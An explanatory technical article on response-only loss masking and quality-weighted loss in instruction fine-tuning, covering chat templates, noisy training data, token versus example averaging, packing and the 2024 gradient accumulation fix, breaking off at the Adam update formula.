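# Response-only loss and quality-weighted loss in instruction fine-tuning

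## How supervised fine-tuning works and where its loss can be weighted

Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction fine-tuning, is the stage of training that teaches a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. Developers collect prompts paired with responses and train the model to produce each response given its prompt. People write some of these pairs, scripts convert others from older datasets, and language models generate many more. The resulting data is usually noisy, with some responses that are wrong, badly written or matched to the wrong prompt. Response-only loss and quality-weighted loss are two ways to control what the model learns from this data. Response-only loss trains the model to predict only the response, with the prompt serving as context. Quality-weighted loss keeps every example but gives doubtful ones less weight.

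### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 32,000 to 128,000 entries. A common word such as "the" is a single token, while "cryptocurrency" splits into several. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. To generate text, software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end token.

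Training compares these probabilities with real text. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model has everything except the last word. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8, its penalty is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If it gives "Paris" only 0.1, the penalty is 2.30. This penalty is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model put on the token that actually came next. It is zero for a model that was certain and right, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) translates two typical averages back into probabilities: a loss of 2.3 corresponds to about 0.1 on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 0.165. (Strictly, these are geometric means over the tokens.)

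A model contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of the loss measures how quickly the loss would change if each parameter changed. In one training step, the software computes the loss on a small batch of examples and uses the gradient to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The strength of that push is easiest to see at the model's output, where the model gives every vocabulary entry a raw score. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target token's score is p − 1, where p is the token's probability, so a token at 0.8 receives an upward push of 0.2 and a token at 0.1 receives a push of 0.9. Tokens the model did not expect therefore receive the strongest push, which matters for noisy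 data because a wrong answer is often unexpected.

Pretraining applies this procedure to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, with every token as a target. The resulting base model continues documents. In an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are a common kind of document. Fine-tuning changes this behavior using the same loss function but different data, a learning rate (the size of each step) roughly ten to a hundred times smaller, and usually a different choice of which tokens count toward the loss. In an exercise that accompanies the RLHF Book, a base model with about one billion parameters rambles and repeats the prompt at first, but after only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning it gives concise answers that stop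 where they should.

### What one training example looks like

Before training, software joins each pair into one token sequence using a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that separate the parts. Suppose the system text is "Answer in one sentence.", the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the answer is "The capital of France is Paris." The sequence contains these three texts in that order, with template markers that open and close the system's, user's and assistant's turns. The prompt is everything the model receives before it answers, apart from the template markers, so it includes both the system text and the question. The response is the answer, which the model must learn to write. The model also has to produce the marker that ends the assistant's turn, even though that marker is part of the template.

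Practice varies on whether template tokens count toward the loss. Most of them carry no information that a model needs to predict, and Roitman advises leaving role markers and separators out. The end marker is different, because a model must learn to emit it in order to end its response. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) therefore counts it as a target along with the answer. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) trains on the prompt's text as well as the response but excludes template tokens. These few tokens hardly matter in a long essay, but when the answer is a single word, the end marker is half of the response.

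### The general loss

One formula covers all the methods at issue. For example i and token t,

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_t w_i\,m_{i,t}\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_{i,t}\mid x_{i,<t})\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the cross-entropy loss from above, where θ denotes the model's parameters and the model predicts token x at position t from all the tokens before it. The other three symbols represent choices the developer makes.

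The mask m decides which tokens count toward the loss. In pretraining it is 1 everywhere. In response-only loss it is 1 on response tokens and 0 on prompt tokens, which common software implements by giving each prompt token the label −100, a value the loss function skips. The model still uses masked tokens as context for everything that follows, but the loss does not penalize it for failing to predict them. The mask can also exclude parts of a response. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* includes incorrect responses in its training data with a mask of 0 on all of their text and 1 only on a closing tag that marks the response as unverified, so the model learns to label the bad answer without learning to write it. On prompt tokens, m can also be set between 0 and 1, a value called the prompt loss weight, to train on the prompt at reduced strength.

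The example weight w is how much an example counts toward the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning sets w to 1 for every example. Quality-weighted loss sets w using a quality score, which is a person's, rule's or model's estimate of how good the example is.

The normaliser Z determines how the sum is averaged. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* divides by the number of unmasked tokens in the batch, Shi and colleagues use a plain sum (Z = 1), and Roitman divides by the length of the single response. This choice can shift weight between long and short examples.

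The mask m and the weight w are separate factors, so a developer can change one without the other, and a fair experiment must change only one at a time. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on mathematics problems in Bangla, compares training on bare answers with training on worked reasoning. It uses the same response-only mask in both conditions, because changing the mask as well would have added a second possible cause for any difference in results.

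### Two examples by hand

Suppose a dataset has two examples, one with a correct response and one with a wrong response (the capital of Australia is Canberra). The probabilities are invented, each word counts as one token, and the end marker is the only template token included.

| Kind | Example 1 | Probability | Loss | Example 2 | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Capital | 0.01 | 4.61 | Capital | 0.01 | 4.61 |
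| Prompt | of | 0.50 | 0.69 | of | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Prompt | France | 0.05 | 3.00 | Australia | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Prompt | ? | 0.50 | 0.69 | ? | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Response | Paris | 0.80 | 0.22 | Sydney | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Response | end marker | 0.90 | 0.11 | end marker | 0.90 | 0.11 |

When every token is counted and both weights are 1, the prompts contribute 8.99 + 9.90 to the loss and the responses contribute 0.33 + 2.41. The total is 21.63, an average of 1.80 over the 12 tokens. About 87% of the total comes from the prompts, mostly because the model could not predict which question was coming.

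Response-only loss keeps the last two rows. Their sum is 0.33 + 2.41 = 2.74, and dividing by four tokens gives 0.68. The model has not changed, so the drop from 1.80 to 0.68 is not an improvement, and loss values computed under different masks are not comparable.

If the first example keeps a weight of 1.0 and the second example's weight drops to 0.5, the sum becomes 0.33 + 0.5 × 2.41 = 1.53. The loss is 0.51 if Z is the sum of the counted tokens' weights (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3), or 0.38 if Z is still the token count of four.

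A more useful measure is the effective share, the fraction of the total loss weight that a group of tokens or examples carries. The two tokens of the wrong response carry 2 of 12 parts of the weight when every token counts, and 2 of 4 under response-only loss. Masking the prompt triples their share, and it also triples the correct response's share, because the mask does not depend on response quality. The example weight distinguishes the two responses and lowers the wrong one's share to one third. Even at half weight, though, the push on the score of "Sydney" is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, more than twice the 0.2 for "Paris", because the model already gave "Paris" a high probability.

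### Noise, and why a model copies it

Real datasets contain many kinds of errors. In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) sorted the errors in three instruction datasets into six categories. One of the datasets was Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024), a study of loss on the prompt, lists errors that volunteers have since repaired in Alpaca, including invented facts, empty outputs, nonsensical instructions and stray control characters. Four kinds of noise matter most when choosing a loss.

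- **A wrong answer.** One Alpaca response puts the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11 at 6.4. It shows its working, 34 divided by 5, which is 6.8.
- **Poor style.** The content may be right, but the response is ungrammatical, badly formatted or missing its spaces.
- **An answer to another question.** The response may be good text that has landed beside the wrong prompt, or it may stay near the topic and miss the request, such as code for computing an average when the user wanted the average.
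- **A garbled or incomplete prompt.** One Alpaca example requests a tweet about an article and supplies, in place of the article, only the words "The article". The response announces the rescue of 63 bears in Thailand.

The last example shows that when a prompt is faulty, training on a fluent response can teach the model to make things up. Weber-Genzel and colleagues class such cases as errors because the model should ask for the missing text.

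The loss does not measure whether a response is true. Suppose that a fraction q of the responses to some kind of question give the same wrong answer, the rest agree on one right answer, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability p. The average loss on the token that decides the answer is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = q. The model that fits the data best is therefore wrong exactly as often as the data, and the same argument holds for a clumsy phrase or a habit of inventing articles. Real fine-tuning runs stop well short of this point because they make only a few passes over the data and start from a base model that may already put most of its probability on the right answer.

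In 2023 experiments, Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that errors in training data sometimes carry over into a model's responses and sometimes have little effect. Because of a processing fault, the instruction-tuned model T0 had seen one prompt template only with empty responses, and it always returned an empty response to that template. But when they trained a three-billion-parameter model on data with about 8% errors, it scored 35.7 on a measure of overlap with reference answers, against 35.9 for a model trained on corrected data. The model trained on the flawed data also correctly answered some items for which it had seen wrong answers. Both scores come from tasks absent from the training data, so they test whether errors spread to other tasks more than whether the model repeats them.

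*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests different kinds of noise separately. It corrupts 20% to 40% of the examples for three small or older models, either by swapping in wrong or unrelated answers or by adding typing and grammar errors to the inputs. Qwen2-0.5B's accuracy at judging whether a review is positive fell from 94.4% to 57.7% when 40% of the labels were flipped, but was 94.2% when 40% of the inputs had typing errors. The damage also depends on the task. Llama-2-7B lost less than two points on a translation measure when 40% of the reference translations it trained on were unrelated sentences.

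Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, found a similar result for prompts with larger and newer models. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled words in the instructions of about 123,000 examples and left the responses unchanged. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.0 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, when every training instruction was damaged, and 65.8 when all were clean. The base model also scored 65.8 without any fine-tuning, so MMLU could hardly have shown any harm. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, however, the model scored 66.2 after training on damaged instructions and 63.0 after training on clean ones. The damage was mild and mostly left the request recognisable, unlike a missing source article.

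It is less clear how many wrong answers the training data can contain before a current model's performance suffers. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of which 10% to 90% were correct. In finance, health and law, performance rose steeply as the correct share increased from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. The paper is inconsistent about sets with only 10% to 25% wrong answers. Its abstract reports a dramatic loss of performance, but its results section reports an insignificant one. Two of its authors work for a company that sells training data. The safer reading is that mostly wrong data does serious harm and that the effect of a small share of wrong answers remains open. According to the RLHF Book, later training stages can also repair some of the damage.

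Noise in the response therefore seems to do more harm than noise in the prompt's wording, at least when the model can still understand the request. This bears on two questions about the loss. The first is whether m should be 0 on prompt tokens or whether the model benefits from learning to predict prompts too. The second is whether, when responses vary in quality, setting w from a quality score produces a better model than weighting every example equally.

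## Response-only loss: what masking the prompt changes

A language model gives a whole sequence a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Write u for the prompt and y for the response. Grouping the factors on either side of the boundary between them and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p_\theta(u,y)=\log p_\theta(u)+\log p_\theta(y\mid u)$$

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the probabilities of the four prompt tokens multiply to 0.000125 and those of the two response tokens to 0.72, giving losses of 8.99 and 0.33. Training on every token minimises the sum of the two losses. Setting the mask to 0 on the prompt removes the term log p(u) and leaves log p(y | u) unchanged.

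This split limits what masking can change. A model flexible enough to fit any distribution could minimise both terms at once, because how often a question occurs doesn't constrain how to answer it. Removing the prompt term would therefore not change the best solution for the response term. If loss on the prompt changes a real model's answers, it does so because the same parameters predict both the prompt and the response, and because data and training steps are finite. Masking also cannot make the model less likely to learn a wrong response, because that response is still in the loss.

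### How a masked prompt still shapes learning

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each token has a list of numbers at every layer, called its representation. Attention builds the representation at one position by mixing in information from earlier positions. The probability of "Paris" therefore depends on the representations of "capital" and "France" and on the parameters that produced them, so the loss on "Paris" produces gradients for those parameters too.

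*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) states that in its architecture the mask only selects loss terms, and gradients from the assistant's tokens still flow back through the user, system and tool tokens. Some descriptions are less precise. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a chat model for Luganda, says that gradients pass "strictly through the assistant generated tokens". The gradients do start at those tokens, but they also flow back through the prompt tokens before them.

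A toy model with one shared parameter, a, illustrates this. The parameter is also the prompt's representation and starts at 1. The model gives the correct response token the probability σ(0.5a) and the next prompt token the probability σ(−0.5a), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the probabilities start at 0.62 and 0.38. The derivative of the response loss with respect to a is −0.5 × (1 − 0.62) = −0.19, so a step of size 1 raises a to 1.19. The response token's probability rises to 0.64 and the prompt token's falls to 0.36, and nothing in the masked loss opposes the fall. If the loss also includes the prompt token, that token's derivative of +0.31 outweighs the −0.19, so the same step lowers a to 0.88 and the response token's probability to 0.61. Raising one token's probability lowers the other's here because a has opposite signs in the two predictions. If the signs were equal, training on either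 token would raise both probabilities.

### The case for masking

The usual argument for masking prompts is that users write them, so the model does not need to. This is true except in special cases, such as a model that has to invent practice questions. *Pearl-Chat* masks prompts to keep the model from "expending capacity" on predicting them. But predicting prompts may still teach the model something useful, since pretraining also consists of predicting text that nobody will ask the model to write.

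In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) trained models on prompts alone. With Tülu-v2, a large mixture of instruction datasets, the trained models improved on their base models on four of five benchmarks. With two smaller datasets, the gains appeared mainly on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. Some prompts contain worked examples, so training on them can include training on answers, which may explain part of the gain. The result is still evidence that prompt tokens can be useful for training. The capacity argument for masking them is probably strongest for very small models, and *Pearl-Chat* reports training for only 4,000 steps on a modest GPU.

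Another argument is that, without masking, long prompts would dominate the loss. If a prompt has 900 tokens and its response has 100, the response gets a tenth of the weight. In general, the response's share is g/(1 + g), where g is the generation ratio, the response's length divided by the prompt's. Each prompt token also tends to have more influence on training than a response token, because base models predict prompts less well. Chatterjee and colleagues measured a lower average probability per token for prompts than for their responses.

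Including prompt tokens dilutes the response's gradient when the developer averages the loss over all counted tokens. With a plain sum, the response's gradient stays the same and the prompt's gradient is added to it. The direction of the step changes in both cases. This supports reducing the prompt's influence, but a prompt loss weight of 0.1 would also do that without masking the prompt entirely.

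The argument for masking most relevant to noisy data is that a model should not imitate the errors in prompts. Users misspell words, paste fragments and ask for harmful things, and a model trained with loss on those tokens learns to write them. Masking removes that training signal. It is less clear how much the signal would matter, because the template marks who is speaking, and a model can learn that users make typing errors without making them in its own turn. Masking also does not remove the effect of a faulty prompt on the response. In the Alpaca example with the missing article, response-only loss still trains the model to write about the rescue of 63 bears, even though the prompt does not mention bears.

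### Which tokens should count

The three arguments lead to the same practical rule, which is to include in the loss the tokens that the model will have to write itself and mask those that something else will supply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on post-training, describes this as training on the tokens that "the model chose".

| Part of the sequence | Who supplies it at use | Mask |
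|---|---|---|
| System text and user's message | Developer and user | 0 |
| Marker that opens the assistant's turn | Software | 0 |
| Reasoning, tool calls and answer | Model | 1 |
| Marker that ends the assistant's turn | Model | 1 |
| Tool result | Tool | 0 |
| Padding (filler that evens out lengths in a batch) | Nobody | 0 |

Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, applies this rule to the two markers around the assistant's turn. Software inserts the opening marker as a cue, so only the closing marker counts toward the loss.

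Developers can mask the end marker by accident. Some models have no separate padding token, and a common shortcut is to pad with the end-of-sequence token. If the software then masks every occurrence of that token, it masks the real endings too. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) avoids the shortcut for this reason, warning that the model "would never learn when to stop generating text". Masking padding by its position in the sequence also avoids this problem. A related mistake is to train with one end marker and generate with another. A base model's default end-of-sequence token may differ from the one its chat template uses, and Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation tells developers to align the two so that responses end.

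#### Earlier turns in a dialogue

A dialogue contains several assistant turns, all of which the model would have to write. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) therefore computes the loss on every assistant turn, so one pass over a dialogue trains the model on each answer given everything before it.

Reasoning models complicate response-only loss because they write out their reasoning before they answer, and some chat templates delete that reasoning from earlier turns. Hugging Face documents that Qwen3's original template does this. The earlier turns then contain answers with no reasoning before them, and loss on those turns would train the model to skip the reasoning.

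*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses both approaches on the same data. Its direct-answer model trains on every assistant turn, while its reasoning model trains only on the last turn and that turn's reasoning. To use the other turns as well, the developers make up to five training examples from each dialogue, each with a different assistant turn as the target. This takes more computation because the model processes the opening of the dialogue again in every example.

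The choice of which turns to train on also matters for noisy data. Suppose an assistant gives a wrong answer, the user objects and the assistant corrects itself. Loss on every turn trains the model to make the mistake and then correct it. Loss on the last turn alone trains only the correction, with the mistake as context, but unfolding the dialogue makes the mistake a target again.

#### Tool results

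An agent transcript records a model reasoning, calling tools such as web search, and continuing from the results. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to examine images by writing code, masks user messages and tool results and computes the loss only on reasoning, tool calls and final answers. No tools run during this training, and the stored results serve as context.

Masking matters more for agent data because most tokens in agent transcripts come from the environment, according to *What Broke & Why*, which also warns that training on tool results teaches the model to hallucinate them. This is plausible, since a model that has learned to predict search results can write its own instead of stopping after the call to wait for the real ones. Software that halts generation at the end of each call would keep invented results from reaching the user, but training would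 still have gone into predicting web pages. *What Broke & Why* gives the warning as practical advice and doesn't compare masked and unmasked runs.

### Misplaced masks and library defaults

A misplaced mask rarely causes a crash, because the loss can still be computed, and it usually still falls. Off-by-one errors are easy to make because the model predicts each token from the position before it, so the software has to shift the labels to match. If the mask in the two-example dataset begins one token late, it drops "Paris" and "Sydney" and keeps only the end markers. The average loss falls from 0.68 to 0.11, but the model learns only to stop.

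*Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026), which fine-tunes Qwen3-4B on transcripts of a shopping agent, reports bugs in templating and masking. One TRL component silently masked past the boundary of the assistant's turn because Qwen3's template had stripped the end marker from every turn but the last. The standard template also produced sequences that differed from the exported transcripts by about twenty tokens, and it lacked the tags the software needs to compute a mask. The developers switched to another package for both templating and masking.

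Truncation can also leave a mask empty. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence, according to Hugging Face. If the prompt alone is longer than that, no response tokens remain and the example contributes nothing to a response-only loss. The formula in *Pearl-Chat* keeps the denominator at 1 or more, which prevents division by zero when a batch has no tokens to count. Printing and reading the tokens that carry a loss in a few examples before training catches most of these faults.

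The default loss depends on the training library and, in TRL, on how the developer stores the data. TRL's documentation shows the same exchange in two formats. If the exchange is stored as a prompt and a completion, TRL computes the loss only on the response. If it is stored as a list of messages, TRL computes the loss on the whole sequence, including the user's question, unless the developer turns on assistant-only loss. That option requires a template with tags around the assistant's text. TRL substitutes a suitable template for common model families such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, but developers must adapt the templates of other models themselves. Levanter, another training library, masks the user's turns in chat data by default, according to its *Dataset Format Reference*. Because these defaults differ, readers can't tell which loss was used from a report that a model had "standard" fine-tuning.

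### What happens to the likelihood of prompts and responses

Chatterjee and colleagues measured how response-only training changes the two terms of the factorisation. They fine-tuned three open models from 2023 and 2024 (Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B) for one pass over 150,000 examples from Tülu-v2. They then compared the tuned models with their base models on training examples, using the average log-probability per token of the prompt and of the response given the prompt.

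The likelihood of prompts fell, but that of responses stayed almost the same except in Mistral. Two smaller Llama models behaved like the 8B one.

The fall for prompts is expected from the toy model when predictions share parameters and only one of them has a loss. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that it might also hurt a model's comprehension of instructions. Their measurement does not establish this, because a model can become worse at writing plausible questions without becoming worse at reading them. For instance, fine-tuning might shift the model's output toward an assistant's style at every position, which would make user text less likely without affecting comprehension. Evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether models trained with some loss on the prompt do better on benchmarks.

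The result for responses is more surprising, since training targeted those tokens. One possible explanation is that averaging hides large changes in a few important tokens. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and training raises the probability of five of them, such as the opening words and the end marker, from 0.1 to 0.9. The full response becomes 9⁵, or about 59,000, times more likely, but the average log-probability rises by only 0.055. Such a change could turn a rambling base model into an assistant and be barely visible in a plot of averages.

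The same result fits poorly with another of their hypotheses, that full weight on responses encourages the model to memorise response patterns. If the models had memorised whole responses, the likelihood of those responses should have risen sharply. But the models had little opportunity to memorise them in one pass over a large dataset, and the likelihood measurement does not cover the smaller datasets, on which the models trained for two and five passes.

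### Training on responses with no prompt

If fine-tuning changes only a few things about how a model responds, the training examples might not need prompts. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* with a method they call Response Tuning. They deleted the user's marker and the instruction from every training example, leaving only the response and the marker that opens the assistant's turn. At test time they restored the usual format, including the instruction.

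Splitting the response term once more shows what this removes. Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives a response when only the assistant's marker precedes it. Then

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid u)=\log p_\theta(y)+\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid u)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

For a prompt x and response y, response-only loss trains log p(y|x), which is the sum of log p(y) and a term measuring how much more likely the prompt makes the response. Response Tuning trains only log p(y), so it can teach the model what responses look like but gives it no examples of which response belongs to which prompt.

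An and colleagues trained four open models with between two and nine billion parameters on only the responses from three datasets, and trained counterparts on the full instruction-response pairs. The base models rarely gave valid answers. After Response Tuning, human raters accepted 84% of the answers from Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those from Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three datasets. The response-tuned models won 37.6% and 40.0% of direct comparisons with their counterparts, as judged by GPT-4 with a correction for length; 50% would mean equal quality.

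Training on instruction-response pairs rather than responses alone helped more when a request had detailed requirements. InFoBench breaks instructions into separate requirements and counts how many a response meets. Llama-3.1-8B met 77% after training on Alpaca's pairs and 69% after training on the responses alone. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 79% and 74%. One test instruction asked for physics questions followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama model put the keywords first and separated them with commas. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same model scored 43.6 and the pair-tuned model scored 51.0. Both scored below the untuned model's 55.7.

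Models also learned when to refuse from responses alone. An and colleagues mixed 100, 200 or 500 refusals, each explaining the safety rule behind it, into sets of 1,000 ordinary responses. The models had never seen an unsafe request paired with a refusal, but they refused unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on such pairs. They needed more refusals in training to reach those rates, and they did not refuse harmless requests substantially more often. To do this, a model has to recognise from its pretraining that a request falls under a rule that appeared only in the responses used for fine-tuning.

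In a further experiment, An and colleagues put a few example responses, without their instructions, in the context of an untuned model. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers about as highly as those the model gave when shown complete instruction-response pairs.

These results support the view that base models can already interpret most requests and that the response loss mainly teaches them to answer as an assistant would. However, responses often restate the question, so Response Tuning still leaves some information about the instructions in the training data. One of the paper's example responses begins by offering to help plan a three-day Paris itinerary, which makes the request easy to reconstruct. An and colleagues present Response Tuning as a test of what base models can do and do not recommend it as a way to train assistants.

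These results make it less likely that a model needs loss on the prompt to understand prompts. Noisy data is still a concern, because response loss teaches style most readily and so will readily teach errors of style in the responses. A wrong prompt can also do harm, even though training with no prompt succeeds. When a good answer is paired with the wrong question, response-only loss raises the probability of that answer after that question, which trains the model to disregard what the user asked.

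## How batching, length and the optimiser alter the intended weights

The mask is the same for good and poor responses, so a developer who wants them to count differently has to use the example weight w. But a weight of 0.5 doesn't necessarily give an example half the influence of one with a weight of 1. Training software also averages the loss over responses of different lengths, splits each batch into pieces and passes the gradient to an optimiser that rescales it. Any of these steps can change an example's influence.

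### Averaging over tokens or over examples

Let n be the number of response tokens in an example, ℓ the loss on one token and B the number of examples in a batch. With response-only loss, the two common averages are

$$L_{\text{token}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\sum_t \ell_{i,t}}{\sum_i n_i}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{example}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{n_i}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}$$

Token averaging divides the summed loss by the number of tokens in the batch. Example averaging takes the mean within each example and then across examples. The effective share of an example with weight w and n tokens is therefore proportional to w × n under token averaging and to w alone under example averaging.

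Suppose a batch contains a good 20-token response with a weight of 1.0 and a poor 400-token response with a weight of 0.5.

| Averaging | Weights | Good response's share | Poor response's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over tokens | Both 1.0 | 4.8% | 95.2% |
| Over tokens | 1.0 and 0.5 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| Over examples | Both 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Over examples | 1.0 and 0.5 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Under token averaging, halving the poor response's weight lowers its share by only about four percentage points. Reducing that share to a third would require a weight of 0.025. If the lengths were reversed, with 20 tokens in the poor response and 400 in the good one, the poor response's share would be 2.4% under token averaging and still 33.3% under example averaging. Which average is safer for noisy data therefore depends on whether the poor responses are longer or shorter than the good ones.

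Developers have mostly chosen between the two averages based on length. *LongWriter* (2024), which trained models to write texts of more than 10,000 words, found that averaging by example hurt performance on long outputs, because each token in a long response then has very little weight. Nvidia had the opposite problem with its open model *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which became markedly worse at tasks with a long input and a short output when trained in a single stage. Performance on those tasks recovered after Nvidia added a second stage that averages within each conversation first. That stage also used longer sequences and additional long-context data, so the change of average may not explain the whole recovery.

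*What Broke & Why* warns that the averaging order can also push a model towards concise or rambling answers in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own responses during training. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset fixes the length of every response, so the averaging order changes only which responses the model fits most closely.

Token averaging also depends on the batch size. If a batch has only one example, the average is over that example's tokens, so the two formulas give the same loss. As batches grow, long responses gain weight relative to short ones.

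### How a weight can cancel

Some software divides a weighted loss by the sum of the weights, which keeps the result on the scale of an ordinary average. This works when the sum covers the whole batch. But large training runs spread each batch over several devices, and if a device holds only one example and divides by its own sum of weights, it computes

$$\frac{w\sum_t \ell_t}{w\,n}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \ell_t$$

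The weight has cancelled, so when the devices average their gradients, the good and the poor response each get a 50% share, even if the poor one has a weight of 0.01.

With several examples per device, the weights cancel only in part. For example, suppose two devices share four responses of equal length, two good with a weight of 1.0 and two poor with a weight of 0.5. The poor pair's share of the effective weight is the intended third if each device holds one response of each kind, but a half if one device holds both good responses and the other holds both poor ones. The effect of the weights therefore depends on how the data was shuffled, and the loss curve doesn't make the problem obvious.

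The remedy is to sum the numerators and the denominators over all devices before dividing. *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021) notes that this is hard to get right when each device's batch is as small as one example, and proposes dividing by the expected number of tokens instead. Since that number is a constant, dividing by it can't cancel a weight.

### Packing

Padding short examples to the length of the longest one in a batch wastes computation. Sample packing avoids most of this waste by joining several examples end to end in one row, up to the maximum sequence length. *Packing Analysis* (2024) compared packing with padding on models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and found that packing greatly reduced training time. Packing requires an attention mask that stops tokens in one example from attending to the others in the row. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (*Bielik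 11B v3*, 2026) generated such masks while training a Polish and multilingual model.

The attention mask separates the examples' contexts, but it doesn't affect how the software averages their losses. Suppose the software averages the loss within each row and then across rows. Each token of the 20-token response has a weight of 1/20 within its row if the response is alone there, but 1/420 if it shares the row with the 400-token response. This 21-fold difference is unrelated to quality.

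*LongAlign* (2024) corrects for this by weighting every token's loss. If an example has N response tokens and the batch has M examples in K packed rows, each token's loss is multiplied by K/(MN). Averaging over the K rows cancels the K, so every example has a total weight of 1/M. A developer could also multiply this factor by a quality weight, which would average the loss over examples in the intended proportions.

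### Gradient accumulation and the 2024 correction

Gradient accumulation allows training with a batch that is too large for a device's memory. The software processes the batch as mini-batches, one at a time, adds up their gradients and updates the parameters once at the end. In an example from Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation* documentation, four mini-batches of eight examples act as a batch of 32.

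The two procedures are equivalent only if they use the same denominator. For years, common libraries divided each mini-batch's loss by that mini-batch's own token count and then averaged the results. In the example with responses of 20 and 400 tokens, doing this with one response per mini-batch lowers the share of the poor, 400-token response from 91% to 33%. The error happens to help in this case, but if the short response were the poor one, its share would rise from 2.4% to 33%.

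The maintainers of Unsloth, a fine-tuning library, described the problem on 15 October 2024 in *Bugs in LLM Training*. They credited one researcher with discovering it in 2021 and another with rediscovering it the week before. When they kept 16 examples per update but split them into more mini-batches, the training loss was higher. Accumulating in higher precision had produced the same effect, which counted against the popular explanation of rounding error. When the maintainers summed the losses without dividing, the loss curves matched. Their fix counts the tokens in the whole batch first and divides by that total. Two days later they reported that they had worked with Hugging Face to correct its trainers.

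Unsloth's post also includes a proof that the faulty version always gives a higher loss, but the proof assumes that every sequence has the same total loss, which makes the loss per token higher in short sequences. Without that assumption, the faulty loss can be higher or lower than the correct one. If the 20-token response averages 0.5 per token and the 400-token response averages 1.0, the correct average is 0.98 and the faulty one is 0.75.

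*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, found the problem when models trained with its own code performed worse than models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips. It traced most of the gap to this error and switched to a plain sum.

Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, measured the effect of the correction more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 46,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, with three runs per setting. Correcting the average raised the mean benchmark score from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. With a second bug already fixed, the correction raised the score from 53.4 to 54.0. The solutions had already passed an automatic check for correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how much the error matters when length and quality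 are related.

The second, more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training on many devices. In runs that kept the optimiser in the computer's main memory, only the first mini-batch's gradient reached the optimiser. With four mini-batches per update, three quarters of the examples had an effective weight of zero, whatever weight the developer had assigned. Fixing this bug alone raised the score from 48.3 to 53.4.

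The error can still occur in up-to-date software when training with quality-weighted loss, which usually requires a custom loss function. According to Hugging Face, its trainer divides the loss by the token count of the whole batch only if the custom function accepts that count as an argument. Otherwise, it divides by the number of accumulation steps. A developer who averages within the function and omits the argument therefore reintroduces the old error. Limozin and colleagues reported that two other libraries, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, still had the error in April 2026.

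### Why AdamW ignores a constant factor

Most language models train with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimiser. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, defined the update for each parameter using two running averages, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \Delta\theta_t=-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

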